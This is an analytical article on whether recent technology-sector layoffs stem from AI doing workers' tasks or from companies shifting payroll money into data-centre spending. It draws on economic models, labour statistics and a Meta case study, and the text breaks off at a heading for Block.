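# Telling AI Substitution Apart from Capital Reallocation in Recent Tech Layoffs

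## Recent tech layoffs and the two explanations that involve AI

Since 2025 the largest American technology companies have cut thousands of office jobs while spending record sums on data centres and chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Companies usually lay people off when sales fall or losses mount, but these companies are making money. Microsoft earned nearly $134 billion in its latest fiscal year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, 2026). By late July, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had cut nearly 50,000 jobs in 2026, about 6% of their corporate staff, according to a Financial Times count in PYMNTS's *Tech Titans Slash 140K Jobs as AI Spending Soars* (2026).

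Two explanations tie the cuts to AI. In the first, AI systems now do the work, so the company needs fewer people for the same output. In the second, the company wants to spend the money that went to salaries on data centres, and it would want to do so even if AI could do none of the employees' work. Other explanations don't involve AI. For example, many of these firms hired heavily during the pandemic and may be shrinking back.

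### The scale of the cuts and the spending

The most widely quoted count of announced job cuts in the United States comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. Technology employers announced 178,450 cuts from January to November 2026, 16% more than the 153,536 in the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Announced cuts across all industries fell by 41% over the same period, to 692,510, so technology's share of the total doubled from 13% to 26%. Part of that increase came from the fall in the total, more than half of which was due to government employers, whose announced cuts dropped by 92%. Technology cuts also slowed late in the year, and the 6,949 announced in November were 44% below the figure for November 2025.

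The spending is capital expenditure (capex), which is money for long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The technology analyst Charles Fitzgerald adds up the plans that the companies give investors each quarter. According to his *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), in October 2026 Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta expected to spend a combined $720–740 billion over the year, up from a little over $640 billion in January. Amazon alone planned $220 billion.

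A company can report a large profit and still run short of cash, which helps explain the opening puzzle. Accountants spread the cost of a server or building over the years the company will use it, so only part of this year's construction spending lowers this year's profit. The company pays the cash much sooner, and this shows up in free cash flow, which is the cash from operations left after capital expenditure. Fitzgerald calculated that the four companies' combined free cash flow was $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, down 70% from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. That gives managers a reason to look for savings in payroll regardless of what AI can do, though the cash figures alone cannot show that they acted on it.

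### What people mean by an AI layoff

*AI substitution* occurs when a company cuts jobs because AI systems now do the work, so the same output needs fewer people. A clear example would be a software company that dismisses half of its support staff after its chatbot begins settling half of all customer queries. The closest real candidates are in customer service, where Salesforce, a maker of business software, cut 4,000 support positions in September 2025.

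*Capital reallocation* occurs when a company cuts a job to move money into AI infrastructure, whether or not AI can do the work. Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, uses Meta as an example in the University of Sydney's *Tech companies are blaming massive layoffs on AI. What's really going on?* (2026). In March 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to lay off up to 20% of its workforce while committing $600 billion to data centres and AI researchers. Gal argues that the layoffs were helping to fund an uncertain investment in future AI, and that no present AI system was replacing the workers. The practice predates the current wave. Quartz (2026) notes that the networking equipment maker Cisco laid off 7% of its staff in 2024, and that its finance chief called the move "reallocating".

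An *anticipatory layoff* is a cut that managers make because they expect AI to do the work later. For example, a bank might dismiss junior analysts in March because it expects software to write their reports by autumn. AI causes such a cut through a forecast, and the forecasts have been poor. In 2025, 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey expected AI to reduce headcount at their organisations within a year. A year later, 14% said it had, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, and 39% expected a reduction in the coming year. The two waves of the survey may not cover the same companies, but the gap between 32% and 14% suggests that many managers misjudge the timing.

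*AI washing* means blaming AI for layoffs that would have happened anyway. Tom's Hardware noted that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has used the term. One example would be an online retailer that doubled its staff in 2021, ended up with too many people, and then announced an "AI-first" restructuring. Gal says companies do this because investors respond better to cuts made for AI than to cuts that follow a bad decision, and notes that AI-related shares have produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

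Capital reallocation and AI washing are easy to confuse because in both cases AI may be unable to do the laid-off workers' tasks. They differ in whether AI contributed to the cut. A company that closes a team to buy chips is telling the truth when it mentions AI, since it would have kept the team without the AI boom, whereas a company that is AI washing would have closed the team anyway.

*AI-attributed layoff* is a useful neutral name for any announced cut for which the employer gave AI as the reason. It leaves open whether the employer was right and which of the AI causes the employer meant. Oracle, the database company, cut 21,000 jobs in 2026 and linked the cuts to its growing investment in AI, which sounds like reallocation. A strategist who lost her job there after more than a decade told the Financial Times that the company had pressed staff to use AI tools and so to train their own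 replacement, which sounds like substitution. Both accounts appear in *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026), the Financial Times piece as reprinted in The Irish Times, and both could be true.

Executives such as Jack Dorsey, co-founder of the payments company Block, say AI tools have made smaller teams sufficient. Gal and the layoff-counter Andy Challenger attribute the layoffs to budgets moving to AI, while Enrico Moretti, an economist at Berkeley, thinks companies overhired and would rather not admit it. Many economists combine the last two views, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Investment Is Reshaping Where Companies Hire*. Amazon has said that AI was not the direct cause of its cuts but presented them internally as a redirection of investment towards AI, according to LeadDev's *Are Amazon, Microsoft, and Meta bankrolling AI with layoffs?* (2026). The two statements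 are compatible if Amazon was denying substitution but acknowledging reallocation.

### Attribution and the counterfactual

A claim that AI caused a layoff compares actual employment with what economists call the counterfactual, the employment there would have been without the AI-related cause and with everything else the same. Suppose a company dismissed 100 people in a year and now has 900 employees, but would have had 960 without its AI tools. The tools eliminated 60 jobs, and the other 40 dismissals would have happened anyway.

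It is harder to work out how many job cuts each cause explains when both act at once. For example, three hypothetical companies might each cut 100 jobs in a year when they both install AI tools and move money from payroll to data centres. They would look identical from outside.

| Company | Cuts with AI tools only | Cuts with budget shift only | Cuts with both | Jobs saved by removing the tools | Jobs saved by removing the budget shift |
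|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose three companies each cut 100 jobs. At company A, AI tools replace 60 support agents and a budget shift closes an events team of 40, so the two effects are separate and add up to the total. At company B, the tools could replace 100 support agents, and the finance department would have closed the same 100 posts to free the money. The agents would still lose their jobs if either cause were removed, so by the usual test neither cause accounts for any of the cuts. At company C, managers would have kept the agents if money had been plentiful or if no tool could answer the calls. Each cause therefore accounts for all 100 cuts, and the two effects add up to 200.

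Only company A has a straightforward answer to what share of its layoffs is due to AI substitution. In the other cases, one can still assign a share by introducing the causes one at a time, crediting each with the extra cuts it brings, and averaging over the possible orders. Game theorists call the result the Shapley value. It gives a 50–50 split at both B and C, so it doesn't show a forecaster that easing the budget would have prevented all the layoffs at C and none at B.

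Company C's situation may also occur across a whole economy. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, found that automation displaces few workers while the economy is healthy and many more during slowdowns. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the history behind this claim in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. Routine work, such as clerical jobs and machine operation, lost a share of American employment in each of four downturns, from the early 1980s to the pandemic recession of 2020, and never regained it. If the pattern holds, a layoff in the next recession could require both the downturn and the software, and researchers could defensibly attribute all of it to either one.

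The comparison also needs a date. If AI will be able to do a job in 2028 and the company cuts it in 2026, AI has either ended the job two years early or eliminated it entirely, depending on how the loss is counted. This problem arises with every layoff made in anticipation of AI.

Only a simulation can compare exactly the same economy with and without AI. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for openings. It runs the economy with and without AI, starting each pair of runs from the same random seed so that chance differences cancel out. When AI cost 70% of a human wage, it raised unemployment by 4.1 percentage points and left 12.2 fewer people in work. When dismissals were made so expensive that firms stopped making them, AI still left 5.0 fewer people in work, because it won openings that people would otherwise have filled.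 Allowing dismissals again reduced employment by another 7.2. The paper ties the larger effect of layoffs to AI being much cheaper than people, as it was in these runs.

Nobody can observe how the American economy would have developed without AI, or without data centres. Empirical studies instead use a comparison, such as occupations that AI can do little to help, firms that have not adopted it, or a projection of the earlier trend. The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the group under study would otherwise have changed in the same way.

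### Layoffs, hiring and net employment

Studies of AI and jobs also differ in what they count. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) gives the official US definitions. Hires are all additions to a payroll in a month, and separations are all departures. Separations include quits, employer-initiated layoffs and discharges, and a remainder that includes retirements. Hires minus separations gives the net change in employment.

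In July 2026, American employers made 5.05 million hires and recorded 5.07 million separations, a net loss of about 18,000 jobs. Quits made up 3.1 million of the separations, and layoffs and discharges made up 1.7 million. With so many people quitting, an employer can shrink fast without laying off anyone by not replacing those who leave.

Challenger counted 692,510 announced job cuts over eleven months, or about 63,000 a month, which is roughly 4% of the monthly layoffs in the official survey. The comparison is loose because the official figure includes dismissals for misconduct and the end of seasonal jobs, while Challenger counts plans, some of which take years to carry out. For example, Procter & Gamble's November 2026 plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% runs to 2030.

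AI-attributed layoffs are an even smaller part, and their gross count can be lower than the net job loss from AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 AI-attributed layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The bank's separate model estimated AI's net drag on employment at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June 2026. The two figures cover different periods, so their ratio means little, but it makes sense that the count is lower, because it includes only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI. It leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave.

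Tracking only dismissed workers can also miss most of the jobs lost to AI. In the simulated labour market, firms dismissed about 22 people per run, and 94% of them found work again at some point. Only about four were still out of work at the end, yet 12 fewer people had jobs than in the simulation without AI. The rest of the loss fell on other people looking for work, who faced more competition from AI applicants and from the newly dismissed.

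In the 2026 figures, any effect of AI is easier to find in hiring than in layoffs. Layoffs stood at 1% of payrolls in September, a historically low rate, and *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reported that hiring and layoff rates held steady in October. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, doubts the large layoff announcements but thinks AI has let companies get by with less hiring than usual. Job openings and hires can give different pictures of hiring, however. In the information sector, which includes much of technology and media, openings fell from 157,000 in July 2025 to 96,000 in July 2026, while hires barely moved, from 70,000 to 68,000. Openings are also volatile. Across the whole economy, the openings rate climbed from 4% in December 2025 to 4.6% in October 2026, and finance and professional services, both fields that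 AI might be expected to hit, led October's openings.

Capital reallocation further complicates the net figure because money saved by cutting jobs at one company can fund jobs elsewhere. Goldman's economists estimate that construction employment linked to data centres has grown by 319,000 more than the broader construction trend since 2022. Those jobs go to electricians and steelworkers and last until the buildings are finished. A programmer laid off to help fund them is included in the layoff count, but the national employment total may not fall because the new construction jobs can offset the loss.

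## What economic theory predicts under each explanation

Economists study AI substitution with models of automation, in which machines take over some of the work and employment then depends on how much more the firm sells. They study capital reallocation with corporate finance models, in which projects compete for a limited amount of money. The two kinds of model predict different patterns of job cuts, although some cuts fit both.

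### Automation and the demand for labour

The usual starting point is the task-based model in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). In this model, production is a list of tasks, and firms assign each task to workers or to capital, meaning machines and software. In a support department, the tasks might include finding a customer's order, deciding on a refund and writing the reply. Automation moves tasks from workers to capital.

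Automation has two opposite effects on labour demand, meaning the total amount employers want to spend on workers. The *displacement effect* lowers it because workers do fewer of the tasks and so receive a smaller share of the income from production. The *productivity effect* raises it because the automated tasks cost less to do, so output grows and firms need more people for the tasks that people still do. Acemoglu and Restrepo add a *reinstatement effect*, which raises labour demand when new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

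Labour demand equals output multiplied by labour's share of it, so it falls when the share shrinks faster than output grows. Suppose workers do 60% of all tasks, measured by value, and AI takes over one percentage point of that share. Labour's share drops from 60% to 59%, a fall of 1.7%, so output has to grow by more than 1.7% for labour demand to rise. In the simplest version of the model, output grows by the share of tasks newly automated (1% here) times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the human cost and the AI cost. If AI does the tasks for 70% of what people cost, output grows by only 0.4% and labour demand falls by 1.3%. If AI does them for a tenth of the cost, output grows by 2.3% and labour demand rises by 0.6%. In this example, labour demand stays the same if AI costs about 19% as much as people.

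Automation hurts workers most when it is barely cheaper than they are, which economists call "so-so" automation. *Displacement Is Endogenous* reports a similar pattern in a simulated labour market. AI raised unemployment by 4.1 percentage points when it cost 70% as much as a human worker, and by 9.2 points when it cost the same. The cheaper AI led firms to expand, and some of the new positions went to people. At equal cost, firms dismissed nobody and unemployment rose only because AI applicants won openings, so substitution can be large without layoffs.

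AI's effect on jobs also depends on how much demand rises when prices fall. If AI does a tenth of a firm's work, the firm needs 10% fewer people for the same output, but if lower prices bring in 11% more orders, it needs about as many people as before. In the simulation, AI raised unemployment by 7.2 points when demand responded weakly to price and by 0.3 points when it responded very strongly.

Other models predict much worse outcomes for employment. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2026) models AI that learns from workers, makes them more productive, and displaces them if they and their employer cannot agree on new terms. With parameters chosen to match American data, the model implies that AI triples labour productivity and reduces employment by 23%, with half of the loss occurring within five years. The model also has a long-run outcome in which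 AI improves without limit and employment grows, so its predictions depend heavily on which path the economy takes.

### The AI Layoff Trap

The task model assumes there are buyers for the extra output. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) examine what happens when the laid-off workers were also the customers.

In their model, several identical firms sell in one sector. Each firm decides once, simultaneously with the others, what fraction of its workers to replace with AI. AI is cheaper per task than a worker, but each additional task is harder to integrate. Workers spend part of their wages on the sector's products, and those who lose their jobs recover only part of their income from new work or benefits. Wages and output stay fixed, and owners spend none of their profits in the sector.

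In the paper's illustrative example, a worker earns 100 and AI does the job for 30, so dismissing the worker saves 70. The worker recovers 30 of the lost 100, which leaves their income down by 70. They used to spend half of their income in the sector, so the sector loses 35 in sales. Seven firms share those sales equally, so the firm that made the cut loses 5 and its six rivals lose 30 between them. After subtracting its own lost sales, the firm gains 65 from the dismissal, so it keeps automating until integrating the next task costs 65. If the seven firms decided together, they would subtract the full 35 in lost sales and stop when the integration cost reached 35. With the paper's integration costs, each firm replaces 65% of its workers, although replacing 35% would maximize their combined profits.

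Firms and workers both end up worse off than if all seven firms had stopped at 35%. By the model's formulas, each firm's profit rises by 1.6% of its original wage bill instead of 6.1%, and workers lose nearly half of their income instead of a quarter.

In general, each firm automates a fraction (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, where *s* is the saving per task, *ℓ* is the sales the sector loses per task, *N* is the number of firms, and *k* measures how quickly integration gets harder. The joint optimum is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The excess automation, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, grows with the number of firms and disappears for a monopolist, which bears all the lost sales. More productive AI increases the excess because each firm hopes to take market share from the others, but the gains cancel when all of them try.

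In the Layoff Trap, each firm's best choice does not depend on what its rivals do. An agreement to automate less would not hold, because each firm would gain by breaking it. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) starts from a similar loss of demand but treats automation as self-fulfilling. How much firms automate can then depend on what they expect of one another, so an agreement could help. In the Layoff Trap, only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the problem, and with these numbers it would be 30 per task. A universal basic income or a tax on profits leaves the automation rate unchanged, because neither alters what a firm gains from automating one more task.

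Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that their simplifications are conservative and that excess automation is probably worse in reality. Some of the simplifications seem to overstate it, though. Fixed output rules out the productivity effect, in which lower costs lead a firm to sell more and keep its staff. The owners' savings also leave the sector, whereas in 2026 much of the money goes to electricians and chipmakers, who spend some of it. In an extension, they let owners spend part of their profits, and the excess shrinks. They also show that firms would automate too little if dismissed workers moved into better-paid jobs. They mention data-centre work as a possible source of such jobs, but note that displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

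The model's distinctive sign would be mass layoffs together with falling profits, which according to the paper would take more displacement than has happened so far. The model predicts the worst over-automation in industries with many competing firms, not at the dominant technology companies. Every layoff in the model happens because AI takes over the task, so it describes only substitution. Explaining a layoff by a company that is short of cash for data centres requires a different model.

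### Investment that competes with payroll

A firm that can borrow as much as it likes at a fair price doesn't need to dismiss workers to fund a new data centre. It will build the data centre if it expects a profit, and keep every worker who is worth their wages. The reallocation explanation therefore requires a *financing constraint*, a limit on what the firm can or will borrow, so that spending more on one thing leaves less for another.

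Giroud and Mueller (2015), in *Capital and Labor Reallocation within Firms*, found direct evidence that this happens. They used new airline routes as events that made investing in one plant more attractive for reasons unrelated to the firm's other plants. A quicker flight from headquarters makes a plant easier to supervise, and so a better investment. They followed American manufacturing plants from 1977 to 2005 and compared each plant with others in the same metropolitan area and year to remove the effect of local booms.

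At firms with financing constraints, the better-connected plant gained $186,000 in investment and five employees. The firm's other plants together lost $179,000 and six employees. Both changes began about a year after the new route opened. Headquarters took most from plants that were less productive, outside the firm's main business or far away. Firms without financing constraints took nothing from their other plants and paid for the expansion by issuing debt and drawing down cash.

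The study is strong evidence that workers can lose their jobs because a different part of the company became a better investment. But it involved small sums, and the favoured plant hired about as many people as the other plants lost. A data centre needs a lot of capital and very few staff, so the same mechanism would reduce a technology company's total headcount.

It is less clear whether the largest technology companies face a financial constraint. *Data Centers*, Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the Columbia finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, reports that they are relying less on their own cash to pay for data centres and more on debt, landlords and private credit. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) argues that these arrangements increase debt while preserving the companies' financial flexibility and credit ratings. That makes them look more like the firms in Giroud and Mueller's study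 that cut no jobs. A company with weaker credit fits the theory better.

Managers can also impose a limit on themselves because investors watch certain numbers. *The real effects of share repurchases* (Almeida, Fos and Kronlund, 2016) compares companies that would have just missed analysts' earnings-per-share forecasts with companies that would have just beaten them. The companies about to miss were much more likely to buy back their own shares, which raises earnings per share because fewer shares divide the profit. These buybacks went along with cuts in jobs and investment. Companies in no danger of running out of money will apparently cut jobs to meet an earnings target. The parallel with the companies now building data centres is only partial, because those companies are cutting payroll while protecting investment.

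Cuts of this kind may also fall on different people. *Do Short-Term Incentives Affect Long-Term Productivity?*, by Fos, Almeida and colleagues, found that firms under earnings pressure cut across the board, regardless of how productive each plant was. The published version, *How Do Short-Term Incentives Affect Long-Term Productivity?* (Almeida, Ersahin and colleagues, 2026), found that productivity fell at both the plants and the firms. In Giroud and Mueller's study, by contrast, firm-wide productivity rose after headquarters moved resources.

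In *Why AI spending, not AI itself, is leading to job losses* (November 2025), Jeffrey Funk, a technology consultant and retired professor, made much the same case as Gal. He relied partly on the claim that generative AI was doing too little to explain the layoffs. That claim has held up poorly, but his financial argument does not depend on it.

### Crowding out in the wider economy

Money can also move between companies. If technology firms take up much of the available capital, a hospital group or a furniture maker may find it harder to pay for expansion and may not create jobs it otherwise would have. Economists call this *crowding out*.

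The economist Paul Krugman roughly estimates the size of the effect in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (2026). He puts the cost of a data centre that draws 200 megawatts at about $8.2 billion and its staff at 50 to 150 people once it is running. The average American worker uses about $700,000 of fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, so the same money spent elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs, about a hundred times as many.

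Krugman then uses Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast that the biggest builders of data centres will spend over $10 trillion through 2032. He concludes that this capital will employ roughly ten million fewer workers than it would have elsewhere. (Simply dividing $10 trillion by $700,000 gives a higher figure, about 14 million.) He expects the lower demand for labour to hold down wages rather than put ten million more people out of work, with most people still finding jobs at lower pay. The idea goes back to David Ricardo, who argued in 1821 that employers who put their capital into machinery might have less left to hire workers.

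The estimate rests on the assumption that data centres replace other investment. Krugman believes all the evidence so far supports this. If some of the money would otherwise have gone to share buybacks, or comes from foreign savers who would not otherwise have invested in America, fewer jobs are lost. The $700,000 is also an average, and the cancelled projects could employ more or fewer people per dollar. The comparison leaves out temporary jobs building data centres and jobs making their equipment.

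Rising prices are one way crowding out could reach firms that have nothing to do with AI. The major AI firms committed about $300 billion to capital investment in 2025, and their demand has pushed up the prices of inputs such as memory chips, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Consumer electronics are already more expensive as a result. A manufacturer that pays more for chips and power has less to spend on expansion.

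Crowding out would be very hard to find in company data, because one firm spends the money and another hires fewer people. A study comparing heavy AI investors with other firms could even get the wrong answer, since the other firms would be losing jobs too.

### One firm, two reasons for the same cut

A small example illustrates the difference between substitution and reallocation. A firm takes in 60 of cash before it pays its staff. Payroll costs 30 and capex costs 20, so free cash flow is 10. Investors will accept a lower free cash flow while the firm is building, but the managers believe it must not fall below 5.

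Suppose capex rises to 28 and AI does none of the staff's work. With payroll still at 30, free cash flow would be 2. The managers need 3 more, so they cut payroll to 27. Suppose instead that capex stays at 20 and AI takes over a tenth of the work. The firm needs a tenth fewer people, and payroll again falls to 27.

| | At the start | Capex rises | AI does a tenth of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash before payroll | 60 | 60 | 60 |
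| Payroll | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| Capex | 20 | 28 | 20 |
| Free cash flow | 10 | 5 | 13 |

From the layoff alone, an outsider could not tell the cases apart. The firms differ in free cash flow, which is 5 for the firm that invested and 13 for the firm that automated, or 12 if the AI tools cost 1 to run.

The two firms would also respond differently if financial pressure eased. If sales bring in 63 instead of 60, the firm that is building data centres can pay everyone and still have 5 left, so it has no reason to cut. The same is true if a bank lends it 3, or if investors accept 2 left over instead of 5. The firm that automated would still cut jobs in each case, because AI does the work more cheaply however much cash the firm has.

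If investors care about profit instead of cash, reallocation leads to layoffs more slowly, because firms deduct the cost of equipment from profit over several years. If the equipment lasts five years, an extra 8 of capex lowers profit by only 1.6 in the first year. But if the firm spends an extra 8 every year, the reduction grows to 3.2 in the second year, 4.8 in the third and the full 8 by the fifth. A firm that wanted to hold profit steady by cutting payroll alone, with no new revenue from its data centres, would make a small cut in the first year and further cuts in each of the next four. So a layoff can follow the spending that caused it by several years, and layoffs could continue for a while after capex stops growing.

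The example assumes that cash before payroll stays at 60 after the cut. That is reasonable if AI has taken over the work, but if the work is no longer being done, the firm could lose revenue. If the dismissed workers had brought in 2 a year, free cash flow would fall to 3 and the managers would have to cut again. Managers therefore have a reason to lay off people whose work brings in little money in the near term, such as researchers on long projects or staff who run internal events.

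### Predictions that separate the explanations

These differences give a set of predictions, which the table below compares, with anticipatory layoffs in a column of their own.

| | AI substitution | Capital reallocation | Anticipatory layoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses their job | People whose tasks AI can do | People whose work brings in little cash soon, or staff across the board | People whose tasks managers expect AI to do |
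| What happens to the work | AI does it | It stops, waits or passes to colleagues | It waits or passes to colleagues until AI is ready |
| Output per worker | Rises, with total output steady or growing | Can rise or fall, with total output likely to fall | Uncertain until AI takes over |
| Timing | After the team starts using AI | After capex rises, or later as depreciation builds up | After a forecast or an impressive new AI system |
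| If the firm has more cash | The cut goes ahead | The cut shrinks or disappears | The cut probably goes ahead |
| If the firm's capex falls | The jobs stay gone | The firm can afford to restore them | Depends on why capex fell |

The mix of jobs cut at a technology company is weaker evidence than it looks, because programmers are both expensive and highly exposed to AI. A firm might cut many of them only to save cash, or because AI now writes its code. A better test is whether programmers fare worse than equally expensive staff whose work AI cannot do. Another test is what happens outside the technology industry. If the cause is substitution, an insurer that uses AI heavily but builds no data centres should also need fewer people. If the cause is internal reallocation, the cuts should be concentrated at the firms building data centres.

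Output per worker alone is a poor test because it can rise under both explanations. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units. If AI takes over the work of ten people, the remaining 90 produce 100 units and output per worker rises by 11%. If the firm instead closes a weak team of ten who produced only 5 units, the remaining 90 produce 95 units and output per worker still rises by almost 6%. Giroud and Mueller's finding that reallocation raised productivity suggests that the second case can happen in practice. Total output is a better guide because it falls only in the second case, though growth elsewhere in the firm could hide the drop.

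Substitution could also fail to produce the expected rise. One study, described in Fortune (2026) by a member of the research team, analysed millions of job-satisfaction reviews and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs. It found that job cuts made employees feel worse about AI, and that employees' feelings about AI are among the strongest predictors of productivity at firms that use it. The layoffs cancelled out the productivity gains that managers expected. A firm may therefore have replaced people with AI and seen little improvement in its accounts.

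How layoffs respond to extra cash probably separates the explanations best, because substitution gives a firm no reason to spare jobs when its finances improve. The ideal comparison would be between two firms with the same AI use and investment, one of which unexpectedly receives more money. Giroud and Mueller used airline routes to make a similar comparison for investment. Without an unexpected change of that kind, researchers cannot easily separate the effect of cash from the effect of whatever produced it. For example, a firm may be short of cash because customers are leaving, which is a reason to cut jobs even without AI.

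If a company cuts its capex and soon restores the jobs it eliminated, that is good evidence for reallocation. Jobs that stay gone don't rule reallocation out, because managers may have found that they can do without them. This test works best when a single company cuts capex while others keep building, because a general collapse in AI investment would also hurt the wider economy and eliminate jobs for other reasons.

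### Where the explanations merge

AI that becomes cheaper to run or more capable can cause both substitution and a rise in capex. More firms find it worthwhile to replace workers with AI, and they rent computing power to do so. Data centres then earn more, so technology companies build more of them. Layoffs and capex rise together even if no company has moved money from payroll to chips. Finding more layoffs at companies with more capex therefore doesn't show that the spending caused the cuts.

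The two explanations also overlap at companies that run AI on their own servers. In the task model, substitution means that capital does tasks that workers used to do, so it always involves spending on capital. If a cloud company dismisses 100 programmers and uses the savings to buy chips that run its coding software, it has moved money from payroll to infrastructure, and the infrastructure does the programmers' work. If it rents the same chips to outside customers and ends the programmers' projects, only reallocation has taken place. The company's capex would be the same in both cases, and one data center may serve both its own staff and its customers.

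In the worked example, both causes can also operate in the same year, as they did at company B in the earlier table. Capex rises to 28, AI takes over a tenth of the work, and a single payroll cut of 3 leaves free cash flow at exactly 5. This firm would fail the cash test for reallocation even though its capex was enough to cause the cut.

Anticipatory layoffs also combine features of both explanations. A survey of executives in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) suggests that companies are cutting staff because of what AI might soon be able to do. Nothing has taken over the work when the cuts happen, as in reallocation, but the cuts fall on jobs that AI seems likely to affect, as in substitution. Managers may also have decided to build data centres because of the same optimistic forecast, so capex rises just as the layoffs begin.

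Events after the layoffs are better evidence about their cause than anything visible on the day. If AI is doing the work a year later, the firm substituted AI for workers early. If the firm has rehired people or brought in contractors, managers misjudged the technology. If the work has ended without being missed, AI may have had little to do with the cut, and the firm may have been overstaffed.

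## What individual companies said and what followed

Six technology companies that cut jobs between 2024 and 2026 gave very different reasons, and later events have supported some of those reasons better than others.

| Company | When | Jobs cut | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 2024 | 7% of staff | Moving money to AI and other growth areas |
| Salesforce | September 2025 | 4,000 in customer support | AI agents handle much of the work |
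| Amazon | October 2025 to January 2026 | More than 30,000 | Too much bureaucracy |
| Block | February 2026 | More than 4,000, about 40% of staff | AI tools make smaller teams sufficient |
| Oracle | 2026 | 21,000 | Growing investment in AI |
| Meta | May 2026 | About 8,000, or 10% of staff | Efficiency, and offsetting its investments |

### Meta

The record is fullest for Meta because reporters obtained its internal documents. On 23 April 2026 its chief people officer, Janelle Gale, told staff in a memo that Meta would lay off about 8,000 people on 20 May and leave 6,000 open roles unfilled. She gave efficiency as a reason (Ruwitch, *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff*, 2026).

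Six days later, on Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li told investors that a "leaner operating model" would help "offset the substantial investments we're making". An analyst asked how much of the cut came from using AI and how much from a need to stay fit. Li did not give a breakdown. She said Meta leaned towards using AI tools to build more products than before, but was also investing heavily and wanted to operate efficiently.

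Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was more direct with employees the next day. He said the company had "two major cost centres", computing infrastructure and people, and that spending more on one left less for the other. He added that employees' use of AI tools was "not the thing that's driving layoffs". These quotations appear in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Meta employees the layoffs are about capex, not AI productivity* (2026) and come from people who shared details of the meeting with Reuters. Miami Herald's *Mark Zuckerberg tells Meta employees AI tools are not driving job cuts* (2026) covered the same meeting but left out the remark about cost centres and said he had not identified the real driver.

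Li and Zuckerberg were describing capital reallocation, but Meta had also planned for substitution. A Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), found that Zuckerberg and his senior team drew up a plan called Project OT in January. Under the plan, AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and a smaller staff would supervise it. Executives explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%, with one wave of cuts in May and another in November. According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* (2026), Meta confirmed the two waves and the 60% figure, but said the figure came from scenarios for certain teams and that it never intended to cut the whole company by that much.

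Zuckerberg's denial could still be literally true, because he was talking about the tools employees already had, while the plan depended on AI agents that Meta expected to improve. That would make the May cut partly an anticipatory layoff. Meta also moved 7,000 people into AI roles that week. Some joined teams building agents to carry out tasks employees currently do, according to The Star's *Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026).

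Zuckerberg called off the November planning the night before the May layoffs. In June he told employees that Meta had made "mistakes" in the overhaul and that he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026, as IANS reported in *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026* (2026). In July he told them that the agents had not advanced as quickly as he and his colleagues expected, according to The News International's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg admits AI strategy 'miscalculated' after 8,000 layoffs* (2026). He still expected benefits within three to six months. If he is right, the May cut was early but not necessarily mistaken.

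Meta's own figures show that by June, changes to the code of its internal systems were up 220% on the previous year, while changes that reached users as new or upgraded features were up only 36%. The Next Web took the gap as a sign that AI agents were producing volume rather than value. But 36% is still a large gain for a company whose headcount had barely changed over the year. In theory, it would let Meta release the same number of features with about a quarter fewer people. That overstates the saving, because major technical and security incidents rose by 40% and the time spent dealing with them rose by 70%. Feature counts also don't measure the work of staff in departments such as sales and legal.

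The evidence for reallocation is mixed too. If a shortage of cash had forced the layoffs, a worse shortage should have led to more of them. Meta's free cash flow fell from $12.4 billion in the first quarter to $784 million in the second and minus $2.1 billion in the third, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Yet Zuckerberg had cancelled the second wave of layoffs. Meta could borrow instead, and its long-term debt rose by about $25 billion in the first half of the year. So it looks like managers chose to limit payroll. Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. By then employees were in open revolt and some investors were questioning the AI spending, so the disappointing agents may not have been the reason.

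Meta (2026) reported 78,865 employees at the end of December 2025. Its second-quarter results (2026) listed 75,472 at the end of June, but that figure still included about 8,000 people laid off in May. Without them, Meta had roughly 67,500 employees, 14% fewer than in December. About 3,400 of that drop came from smaller cuts and from departures that outnumbered new hires, and the rest came from the May layoffs.

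### Block

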